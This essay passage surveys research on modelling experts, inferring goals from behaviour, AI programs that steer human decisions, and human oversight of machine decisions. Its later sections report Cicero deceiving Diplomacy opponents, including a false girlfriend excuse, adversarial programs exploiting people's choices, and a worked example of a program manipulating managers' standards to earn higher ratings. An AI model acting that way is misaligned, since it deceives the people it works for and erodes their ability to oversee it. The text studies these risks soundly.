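psychologist = *GR*ₑ*R*ₛ + *C*√(1 − *R*ₑ²)√(1 − *R*ₛ²)

model = *GR*ₑ

On average, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The typical model's accuracy was therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. Perfect consistency raised its accuracy by 0.31 × (1 − 0.77), or about 0.07, and leaving out some of the psychologist's insight lowered it by about 0.05. The typical psychologist's accuracy was 0.28. The models' advantage was small, but 25 of the 29 were more accurate than the psychologists they copied.

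The models did not need many examples. When Goldberg built them from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72% of the comparisons. Goldberg measured how well a model predicts an expert's choices (0.77) and how well it does the expert's job (0.31 against 0.28). He did not test whether a model can discover a goal, because the researchers had set the task.

Later studies found similar results for other tasks, though the advantage over real experts is doubtful. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, including forecasts of bankruptcy, violence and the weather. On average the models' accuracy was 0.07 higher than the judges'. The difference was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). A company that replaced its experts with models of them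 could reasonably hope to lose little accuracy, but it shouldn't count on a gain.

Most of the judges in these studies worked from written profiles. Somebody had already decided which facts mattered and turned them into numbers, and the judge and the model received the same numbers. In a hospital bed meeting, by contrast, much of the work is bringing up facts that nobody has recorded.

### How much of the expert is in the model

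In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes describes how he and Bernard Corrigan tested whether a model that outperforms the judge it imitates has captured his expertise. For each of five tasks, they generated 10,000 models with random weights. They fixed only the direction of each weight, so that better test scores, for instance, always raised a student's predicted grades.

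| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Predicting students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Estimating values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

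The numbers are average correlations with the right answer. Random weights did about as well as weights copied from the judges, and equal weights did better than copied weights in every task. The judges' weighting therefore contributed little. Like the "model" in the good regulator theorem, a model of a judge is just a rule for turning inputs into responses, and many rules give nearly the same responses.

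The experts' other contribution was knowing what to look at. Dawes cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the coded features did predict survival. The doctors had noticed the right things but combined them badly. A hospital that replaced its doctors with the formula would lose the observations the formula needs.

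A model has less room to improve on a group's judgment than on one person's. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings in Goldberg's study scored 0.35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model. A model of that average scored only 0.33, because averaging had cancelled out most of the individual fluctuations. But Goldberg's psychologists all saw the same profiles, whereas the people at a bed meeting bring different information, so an average of their opinions would miss much of what they gain by talking.

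Another study that Dawes reports did deal with people who knew different parts of a problem. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on those points: how well each would stop an attacker, how badly it would injure him, and how much it would endanger bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how important each point was, so the researchers weighted all three equally. The bullet chosen this way was more effective and less dangerous than the one in use, and the city council accepted it.

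### Asking the experts

Engineers tried the same approach on a larger scale in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that apply knowledge taken from specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It stored this knowledge as rules and worked backwards from the decision it had to make. To choose a drug, it looked for rules about which bacteria were likely, then prompted the doctor for the facts those rules required.

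*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors in prescribing for ten difficult cases of meningitis whose cause had not yet been identified. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked the cases. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries that MYCIN received. The researchers also included the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

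The evaluators accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. The best specialist reached 62.5%, only two fewer acceptable ratings than MYCIN out of 80. With ten cases, that gap is too small to show that MYCIN was better than the best specialists, but the results suggest that it was about as good. MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable infection, while two of the specialists each failed to do so once.

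The evaluators disagreed so much that a score of 65% is better than it sounds. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin alone. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable, so no prescription could have satisfied all eight.

The experiment measured MYCIN's competence, not whether it would make the same choice as any particular specialist. MYCIN's builders had supplied its goals, and doctors had taken each patient's history, carried out the examinations and reported the results. Like Goldberg's models, MYCIN started from information that people had already collected and put into usable form.

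### Why doctors never used MYCIN

Despite these results, MYCIN never entered routine use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains why. MYCIN's builders never ran a full clinical trial, because they expected doctors to reject the program for reasons unrelated to its advice. Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The doctor also couldn't volunteer an important fact before the program asked about it.

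Keeping the knowledge up to date was another problem. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford just as the program needed rules for more kinds of infection. Active work on the program had ended by late 1978, and over the next five years a new generation of antibiotics made its advice obsolete. Extracting knowledge is therefore a continuing job that requires people who still have the knowledge. A hospital that let a program replace its specialists might later have nobody left to correct the rules.

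For their next program, ONCOCIN, the builders chose a task that suited the method better. The program advised on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans, and written protocols already contained much of the knowledge it needed. Doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in 1981. A session took five to seven minutes and replaced a form they would otherwise have filled in by hand. The builders still had to ask specialists how the program should respond to unusual cases.

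Most tasks had no such document to start from. Bennett and Engelmore write in *Experience Using EMYCIN* that getting expert knowledge into a form a program can use is a well-known and crucial bottleneck. *Knowledge Engineering* defines knowledge acquisition as both transferring and transforming expertise, and the transformation is often harder. For example, a nurse may tell an engineer that she worries when a patient "looks grey". Before a program can use this, someone has to decide what counts as grey and who or what will observe it.

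### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Some of the bottleneck comes from tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully state. Most people can recognise a friend's walk, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd. *Learning linear causal models* gives the example of chess. Every serious computer chess project has had human advisers, but strong players are notoriously bad at explaining their skill, and the good programs don't rely mainly on rules taken from them.

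Chess also shows that a machine can become competent without recovering the experts' way of thinking. But the rules of chess define exactly what counts as winning. A hospital has no equally complete definition of a good allocation of beds, and some of what is missing may also be tacit. A manager may recognise a bad allocation when she sees it but be unable to say in advance what would make one bad.

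Specialised interviews can recover some of this knowledge. In cognitive task analysis, an interviewer takes experts through their work to find out where they make decisions, what makes those decisions hard and which strategies they use. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, drew on such analyses of three scientific tasks, including genome annotation. They note that these methods can reveal tacit knowledge, but that the rules for applying it often remain hard to define. Kaliardos and Hansman (1999), in *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, write that designers who know they don't fully understand a task have reason to leave some decisions to the operator's judgement.

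Some of the knowledge missing from the records isn't tacit. The chair of a bed meeting can easily say that a lift is broken, even if nobody has entered it in the database. A program based on a language model has an advantage over MYCIN with facts like this, because it can read a porter's message or ask a question in ordinary English without an engineer turning each fact into a rule. But it still has to detect that something is missing. If the records show two free beds on the fourth floor, the program may not ask about the lift.

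### Learning from behaviour at scale

With enough examples, a program can learn from behaviour without anyone choosing the relevant features for it. The most ambitious attempt so far is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They further trained Llama, Meta's general-purpose language model, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants. Each transcript described the task, then recorded what a participant saw and chose.

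Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict the choices of participants who were left out of its training data. It did better than models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made, was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models. This is roughly equivalent to giving the choice a person made a 64% chance rather than a 57% chance.

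They also tested Centaur on tasks that differed from those in its training: a familiar task with a new cover story, a two-option task with a third option added, and a kind of logical reasoning problem that the training data didn't include. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the original language model did.

All these tests measure how well Centaur predicts people's choices. They don't show that it can do anybody's job, and a model that predicts people well will also predict their mistakes. Binz and colleagues also presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human thinking, and several psychologists objected. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that a model can match human choices without working as people do, and pointed out that Centaur can remember far longer strings of digits than any person. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with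 an order to give the same answer every time. Someone who understood the new instructions would have obeyed, but in some of the tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did. It had apparently learned patterns in the sequences of choices that didn't depend on the task.

The objection doesn't change how well Centaur has predicted decisions, but it matters for a controller. A program that predicts a ward manager's decisions from a pattern that happens to accompany her reasons may fail when the pattern changes but her reasons don't. Centaur's training tasks were also short experiments that a few paragraphs of text could describe completely, and most participants were not experts at them. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a program could learn how a surgeon decides which operation to cancel.

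### Recording people at work

A company could record its expert staff at work and use the logs to train an agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps. Software can log the documents they open, the messages they send, and every click and keystroke. The logs would include habits that an expert would never think to mention in an interview, as well as any differences between how people actually work and the official procedure.

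But a log records what people did and only part of what they noticed. Suppose the invented hospital records its operations manager, and the log shows her opening the surgical list, pausing for 40 seconds and then moving a patient. During the pause, a nurse at the door told her that the patient's daughter could take him home. An agent trained on the log would learn that she moved the patient but not why, and it might link the move to something irrelevant on the screen. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because they would also leave out what the nurse said. Adding a microphone might help, but everyone would lose some privacy.

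Logs contain mistakes too. Averaging over many examples removes random errors, as it did for Goldberg's psychologists, but not errors that everyone makes. If every manager at the hospital overestimates how long patients need to recover from hip surgery, an agent that imitates them will do the same. The hospital could instead train the agent on results, such as how many patients had to return within a month. But to choose which results to count, the hospital would need to know the managers' goals, which are part of what it was trying to learn.

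Staff who think the agent will replace them also have little reason to demonstrate their best methods. A detailed record of how each person responds to different messages could help a program influence them.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal goals

Even a complete record of someone's behaviour would leave her goals uncertain. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, infers a person's goal from her actions by assuming that she pursues it well. But people often make mistakes, and a program that allows for them has to infer both the person's goal and the mistakes she makes from the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann examine this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

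Suppose that a ward manager keeps one bed empty every morning.

| What she wants | How she decides | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| A bed in reserve for emergencies | She judges the need correctly | Keeps one bed empty |
| Every bed in use | She overestimates how many patients will arrive | Keeps one bed empty |

Both explanations predict the same behaviour, but the program should protect the empty bed if the first is true and fill it if the second is. A program that chose the wrong explanation could predict her behaviour perfectly and still give her the wrong help.

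Let π stand for what a person would do in every possible situation, *R* for her goal, and *p* for the way she turns a goal into actions, so that *p*(*R*) = π. Observing her can reveal at most π, and many combinations of *p* and *R* produce it. She might be perfectly rational, with the goal of doing exactly what she does. She might have no goal and act from fixed habits. She might even want the opposite of what she seems to want and always choose the action that serves her goal worst.

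Armstrong and Mindermann show that a program can't rule out these absurd explanations by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. A program that contains the person's true goal and her true way of choosing can also generate her behaviour, so describing the behaviour alone takes hardly any more code than the true explanation. Turning that description into one of the absurd explanations takes only a few more lines. The absurd explanations are therefore never much more complicated than the true one, and they may well be simpler.

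The result means that finding out what other people want requires combining observation with assumptions about how their choices relate to their goals. One plausible assumption is that people serve their goals better when they have better information. The hospital could then give the manager a reliable forecast of the day's arrivals. If she releases the bed, she was probably overestimating demand, and if she keeps it, she probably wants a reserve. Without the assumption, her response to the forecast would not help distinguish between these explanations.

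The program could also ask her. Her answer is a kind of behaviour too, so the program has to assume that she is honest and knows what she wants, but people assume this about one another every day and are often right. The program also doesn't always need a precise answer. In Denver, all but eight bullets were worse than some other bullet in both effectiveness and safety, so any weighting of the two would have led to one of those eight.

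The wording of the program's questions affects the answers. "How many beds do you need in reserve?" presupposes that the manager wants a reserve, and if she is busy, she may name a number without considering whether she does. The program would then record its own suggestion as her goal.

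## Experiments in which machines steer people's decisions

A program that can change a ward manager's answer by rewording a question may also be able to change what she does. Researchers have measured this kind of influence in simple choice tasks, investment and negotiation games, and conversations about politics and charity.

### Practising on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs to steer people's choices. The programs learned by trial and error and needed far more practice than volunteers could provide, so the researchers first built a stand-in for the volunteers. They recorded people doing a task without manipulation, then fitted a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far.

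They then let a second program, the adversary, practise on this network. The adversary controlled what the network would see or win next and earned a reward whenever the network behaved as the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the trained adversary on new people recruited online.

| Task | People behind the model | New people tested | Adversary's aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Make people prefer one square | They chose it 70% of the time, against 50% for an even split |
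| Pressing a key for some shapes but not others | 770 | 139 | Cause mistakes | 11.7 mistakes, against 9.5 with shapes in random order |
| Investing with a partner | 232 | 209 | Earn as much as possible | It earned more than a partner that repaid at random |
| Investing with a partner | 232 | 155 | Equalise the two players' earnings | The gap was smaller than with random repayments |

In the first task, people repeatedly chose the left or the right square, and a smiley face meant they had won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't make its target square pay more often. It assigned the target's rewards to trials where people were likely to choose the target, and the other square's rewards to trials where people were unlikely to choose that square.

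This shows that timing alone can create a preference. But always choosing the left square would have won exactly as much as always choosing the right, so the adversary was steering people between equally good options, with a cent at stake each time. A surgeon who believes that her patient needs an operation today would probably be harder to steer.

In the second task, people saw 350 shapes and were supposed to press a key for nine-tenths of them. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about how anyone responded. It spread the shapes that required no key press over the whole task but put more of them near the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake. This caused a modest increase of about two mistakes per person.

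The investment task gave the adversary a chance to exploit people's trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and sends an amount *x* to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns an amount *y*. The investor finishes the round with 20 − *x* + *y* and the trustee with 3*x* − *y*. Together they have 20 + 2*x*, so both can gain from a large investment, but the investor gains only if the trustee returns more than *x*.

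People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. The version trained to earn as much as possible began with high repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. The other version aimed for equal earnings, which in a single round requires a repayment of *y* = 2*x* − 10 for an investment of *x*. If the investor sends 10 and gets 10 back, both finish with 20. If she sends less than 5, no repayment can make their earnings equal, so this version also repaid cautious investors generously at first to encourage larger investments. Investors might have found it hard to tell from the early rounds which version they were playing.

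### How much the adversary had to know

Dezfouli and colleagues used very small networks to stand in for people, with between three and ten internal units, according to their *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. A program can therefore influence people in a narrow task without anything close to a full model of how they understand it. The networks were fitted to data from ordinary play, so an organisation might already have the data it needs in its routine records.

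The adversary had to be trained on a model that fit the decision-maker. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. This adversary got the algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the network fitted to people to choose it only 58% of the time. The adversary trained for people got the algorithm to choose the target 55% of the time.

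The adversaries were also slightly less effective on real people than on the network (70% versus 76% in the task with two squares). One possible reason is that the two groups of volunteers differed. Another is that manipulation may push people into situations that ordinary records don't cover, where the model predicts poorly. For example, ward managers who noticed a pattern in the program's messages might start to behave in ways not found in the records of past mornings.

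### Steering that people vote for

The trustee trained for equal earnings shows that the same method can be used to benefit the people it acts on, but the researchers had decided what was fair. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let the players decide what was fair by voting.

The game has four players and lasts ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player privately decides how many coins to pay into a common fund, which is multiplied by 1.6 and divided among the players according to a rule. If the rule always gives equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin she pays in, so she does best to pay nothing, although everyone would gain if everyone paid.

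Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three players have 2 coins each and contribute both coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three traditional rules divide it very differently.

| Rule | Basis for payment | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins paid in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
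| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins paid in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

*Deep mechanism design* explains why it is hard to choose a rule when players start out unequal. The poorer majority dislikes the libertarian rule, but more egalitarian rules discourage the richer player from contributing.

Koster and colleagues used data from about 4,000 earlier sessions to train neural networks to imitate how people contributed. They also gave these simulated players a voting formula that made a player more likely to vote for a rule the more it had paid her relative to her starting coins. A program then searched by trial and error for the rule that would win the most votes. In the final test, new groups of people played ten rounds under each of two rules, then voted on which to use for four more paid rounds. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's votes.

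The program's rule won 66% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61% against the libertarian rule and 55% against the liberal egalitarian rule. However, it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal games. It also won 62% of the votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote.

The winning rule paid people according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. This put strong pressure on players to contribute, and most preferred to play under this rule.

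Basing the rule on records of real behaviour also helped. The researchers designed another rule using simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When starting amounts were unequal, this rule paid so much to the poorer players that the richer one soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less. It won only 43% of the votes against the rule based on human data.

### When people can be said to endorse it

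Koster's program and Dezfouli's adversaries were trained in nearly the same way, on models of people, and both changed what people did. But Koster's players had tried an alternative, could vote against the program's rule, and had money at stake in the vote. Dezfouli's participants had no say in what the adversary steered them toward.

Those three features make a reasonable but incomplete test of whether people endorse being steered. Koster's players learned how each rule worked only by playing under it, and nobody told them which rule a machine had designed. Some might have voted differently if they had known. A majority can also endorse a rule that harms the minority, which Koster and colleagues acknowledge as a danger of their method. They present the method as a way to design policies for people to consider, and say it is not an argument for government by AI.

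A program can also make people better off without winning their approval. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, rewarded a program for players' total earnings instead of their votes. In each round it gave four players resources from a shared pool. They could keep these or return some to the pool, where the returned resources grew by 40%. The program learned to stop giving to players who returned nothing, typically for one to five rounds, and then to make them a generous offer to encourage them to contribute again. Its players earned about 150% more than those under the best of three simple rules.

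The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated the program. The rule shared resources almost equally when the pool was nearly full, and otherwise gave more to whoever had returned the most. Players earned more under a retrained version of the program, but they rated the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play under it again.

People may be willing to give up some money for a rule they can follow, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the rule's simplicity from the effects of explanation and equality. The researchers explained the simple rule to its players, but told the program's players only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The simple rule also left players more equal.

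### Negotiating with people

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (*Science*, 2022) presented Meta's Cicero, which, unlike these programs, used language. It also had to deal with people who were making plans with one another. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and they don't have to keep their promises.

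Cicero began each turn by predicting what everyone would do. A model trained on records of human games estimated each player's likely moves from the board and the conversations. A planning program then adjusted these estimates on the assumption that players look for good moves but don't stray far from normal human play. For each player, it looked for a strategy π that gave a high value of

*u*(π) − λ*D*(π, τ),

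where *u* is the player's expected result, τ is the predicted human strategy, *D* measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the penalty for departing. With a very large λ, the planner would expect people to play exactly as the records suggest. With λ at zero, it would expect them to play purely for advantage.

The planner then chose moves for Cicero and for the player Cicero was writing to. A language model turned these moves into a message, such as a proposal to attack a neighbour together. Other programs discarded messages that made no sense or would damage Cicero's position. Cicero recalculated its plan as replies came in.

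Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an anonymous online league against 82 people, who did not know they were playing a machine. Its average score was 25.8%, about twice its opponents' average of 12.4%. An equal share among the seven players in a game would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players who played more than one game.

Cicero's high score may reflect how well it moved its pieces rather than how much it influenced the other players. To examine this, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen further games in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. Cicero again won more than the people did, but it was worse at persuading and deceiving. Most of its success apparently came from strategy, so it is weaker evidence of machine persuasion than its scores suggest.

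### Whether Cicero deceived its opponents

Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest because they had designed its messages to match the moves it was planning. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception* (2024), a survey of deceptive AI systems. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea. It then promised England support if anyone entered the North Sea, and told Germany that England trusted it. In another game, a technical fault made Cicero pause, and it explained the pause by claiming to be on the phone with a girlfriend.

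The disagreement is partly over what counts as deception. If Cicero proposes an alliance, receives a better offer and changes its plan, its first message was accurate when it was sent, but the other player still loses by relying on it. Even if only messages that were misleading when sent count as deception, the message to England looks misleading, and the claim about the phone call was plainly false.

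People who play Diplomacy accept that others may lie to them, so Cicero's conduct did them little wrong. A hospital could not excuse its program on those grounds. Cicero also shows that checking each message against the current plan is not enough to keep a program from misleading people, because the plan may change after the message is sent.

### Persuasion by current models

Cicero was a specialised system, but researchers no longer need to build one to study persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instructed general-purpose models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, to persuade people by providing information. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

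In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The discussions lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above control | AI's lead over them, in points |
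|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters were strong opponents. They included four world champions, chose the issues, and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. The best performers won prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

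The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of such claims correlated closely with persuasiveness.

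False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. Someone who has to approve a program's decisions is in a similar position if the program gives dozens of claims in support of each one and she has no time to check them. Limiting the length and speed of the program's messages might remove much of its advantage, but the experiment changed both together, so it can't show which matters more.

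### From opinions to donations

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change a rating without giving anything up. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

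The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they were typing to strangers and couldn't paste in prepared text. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may do better face to face, or with someone who already trusts them. A pound is also a small sum, and the participants had only just received it.

Most of the effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received another pound about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

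The fading of these effects would offer little protection in a bed meeting, where staff decide within minutes and a program could present its arguments again the next morning. It would offer more if the danger is a lasting change in what the staff want. No participant in these experiments talked repeatedly with the same AI about the same subject over several months, so it remains unclear whether the effects would accumulate.

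### Why rewarding approval can backfire

Rewarding the program only when people approve of what it does prevents harmful steering if their standards stay fixed. If the program can change those standards, it can earn more approval either by serving people better or by getting them to approve of something easier to achieve.

Suppose the managers of the invented hospital rate its program out of ten each day. They care mainly about putting patients on suitable wards, which is difficult, and they give the program 6 a day. The program could instead spend ten days sending them messages that praise full wards and play down the harm of putting patients on unsuitable wards. The managers would dislike this and give it 4 a day. But by the eleventh day they would care mainly about keeping beds full, which is easy, and they would give it 9 a day from then on.

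Over *n* days, the program earns 6*n* if it leaves their standards alone. If it changes them, it earns 40 + 9(*n* − 10), or 9*n* − 50, for *n* of at least ten. Changing them therefore earns more if *n* is 17 or more. A program that learns by trial and error can learn to do this without anyone intending it. It only needs to happen to try such messages and receive the higher ratings that follow.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues give this problem a general form. Designers usually assume a single reward function, which scores each action by a fixed standard. Carroll and colleagues let the standard vary. If θₜ is the person's standard at time *t*, *s*ₜ is the situation and *a*ₜ is the program's action, the program collects

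Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θₜ).

The program's actions can affect later situations and later standards, and the sum rewards it equally for improving either.

Each obvious remedy has a drawback. A program that optimizes only the next day's rating has no incentive to give up points now for easier standards later, but it also can't plan a week of admissions. Judging the program by the managers' original standards removes the incentive to change them, but the program would keep applying those standards even after the managers had changed their minds for good reasons, such as new evidence that patients recover faster at home. Judging it by their final standards would encourage the influence that the hospital wants to avoid. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining the program's goal and conclude that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the program too cautious.

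The Democratic AI experiment avoided the problem because its simulated players voted by a fixed formula. The program could win more votes only by changing how players behaved and what they were paid, and it could not change what they valued. A hospital that trained its program on the daily reactions of real staff would not have that protection.

### When people can confer and resist

Participants in these experiments had little reason or opportunity to resist. Most were anonymous strangers who spent less than an hour on a task for small sums. A ward manager, by contrast, would deal with the same program for years, and a patient could die if she gave in to it too easily. She could also ask other managers what messages they had received, and they might discover that each had been told that all the others had already agreed.

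The shared-pool game excluded such contact. Koster and colleagues point out that in earlier research people looked after shared resources better when they could talk, vote to exclude free riders or make binding agreements. They wanted to know what a planner could achieve without any of this, so their results don't show how well it would control a group that could organise against it. Cicero's opponents did talk to one another, but they had no reason to discuss how to handle a machine.

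More time could help the program, which would collect more data on each manager, or the managers, who would learn how it behaves and perhaps how to manipulate it. In a later version of the shared-pool game, groups played three games in a row with the retrained program, and their earnings rose from the first game to the third. Familiarity made this program more effective, but its actions served the players' interests. People who gradually realised that a program was exploiting them would have good reason to stop cooperating.

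Discussion among colleagues could also spread the program's influence. If the program persuaded one respected surgeon, she might convince colleagues who would have ignored a message on a screen. A trial could test this by running the same program for several months in groups that can discuss it and in groups that can't. The researchers would have to record the members' goals beforehand to tell later whether the program had served those goals or replaced them.

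## Experiments on whether people can understand and check machine decisions

Staff who suspect that a program is steering them need a way to tell whether its decisions are good. They could try to predict what it will do next, understand why it made a decision, or check its results, and someone who can do one of these may not be able to do the others. The operations manager of the invented hospital may know from experience that the program always keeps two beds free on the fourth floor, but not know why. She may know that it sent a patient to ward 6 because that was the nearest free bed, but not whether ward 6 was right for him. She can confirm within a minute that it hasn't put two patients in one bed, even if she doesn't know how it works.

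Writers on AI oversight often treat understanding as essential. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, examine meaningful human control, a principle from debates about autonomous weapons. In their account, people must understand how a system makes decisions and be able to correct it when it goes wrong. If they are right, a hospital couldn't safely let a program assign its beds if nobody could follow the program's reasoning, however good its record.

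### How long chess teams stayed ahead

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but for years afterwards a person working with a chess program could still play better than the program alone. In freestyle chess, a player may consult any computer during the game, and players call such a pairing a centaur. The largest freestyle tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008. *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains that the human partner mostly decided which program to follow when several disagreed. The human usually didn't contribute better chess judgement than the machine's.

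*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by freestyle teams with 849 by computers alone from the same years, using a later program, Stockfish 4, to grade the moves. Ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, the teams took 85 of the top 100 places, compared with about 50 expected if the two groups were equally good. Ranked by the average size of their errors, they took slightly less than half. The second comparison may be unfair to the teams, because many of the computers' best results came from matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while the teams had 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds per move. The evidence that the teams were better than computers alone is reasonable but not overwhelming.

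The advantage also depended on how much time the players had. According to Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the best teams of people and programs beat programs alone in 90-minute games around 2008, but by 2013 some commentators doubted that the teams were still better. In games of a minute or less, people had stopped being useful long before. They still seemed to help in correspondence chess, where players have a day or more for each move and can investigate positions that the programs evaluate differently.

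That advantage has shrunk too. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes a 2017 game in which he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a move he had prepared in advance. Programs had missed the move because a shallow search suggests that it loses a piece. Such discoveries became rare once programs based on neural networks spread. Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Strong tournaments now regularly end without a win.

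When almost every game ends in a draw, results can't show whether the people contribute anything. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests with low confidence that they do, by telling the computer which lines to analyse. A team can be weaker than its program if the human overrules the program at the wrong times. Some people argue that this can't happen because the human can always play the program's move, but the human has to know when to do so. If a program blunders once in 1,000 moves, a player who overrules it on ten of them, including the blunder, corrects one mistake but could introduce up to nine others.

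Some writers on AI call the time when human-machine teams beat both people alone and machines alone a "cyborg period", and expect many fields to go through one. Chess fits fairly well, though the period ended earlier in fast games than in slow ones and may not have ended in the slowest. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the length of its cyborg period is weak evidence of how long one would last in a hospital.

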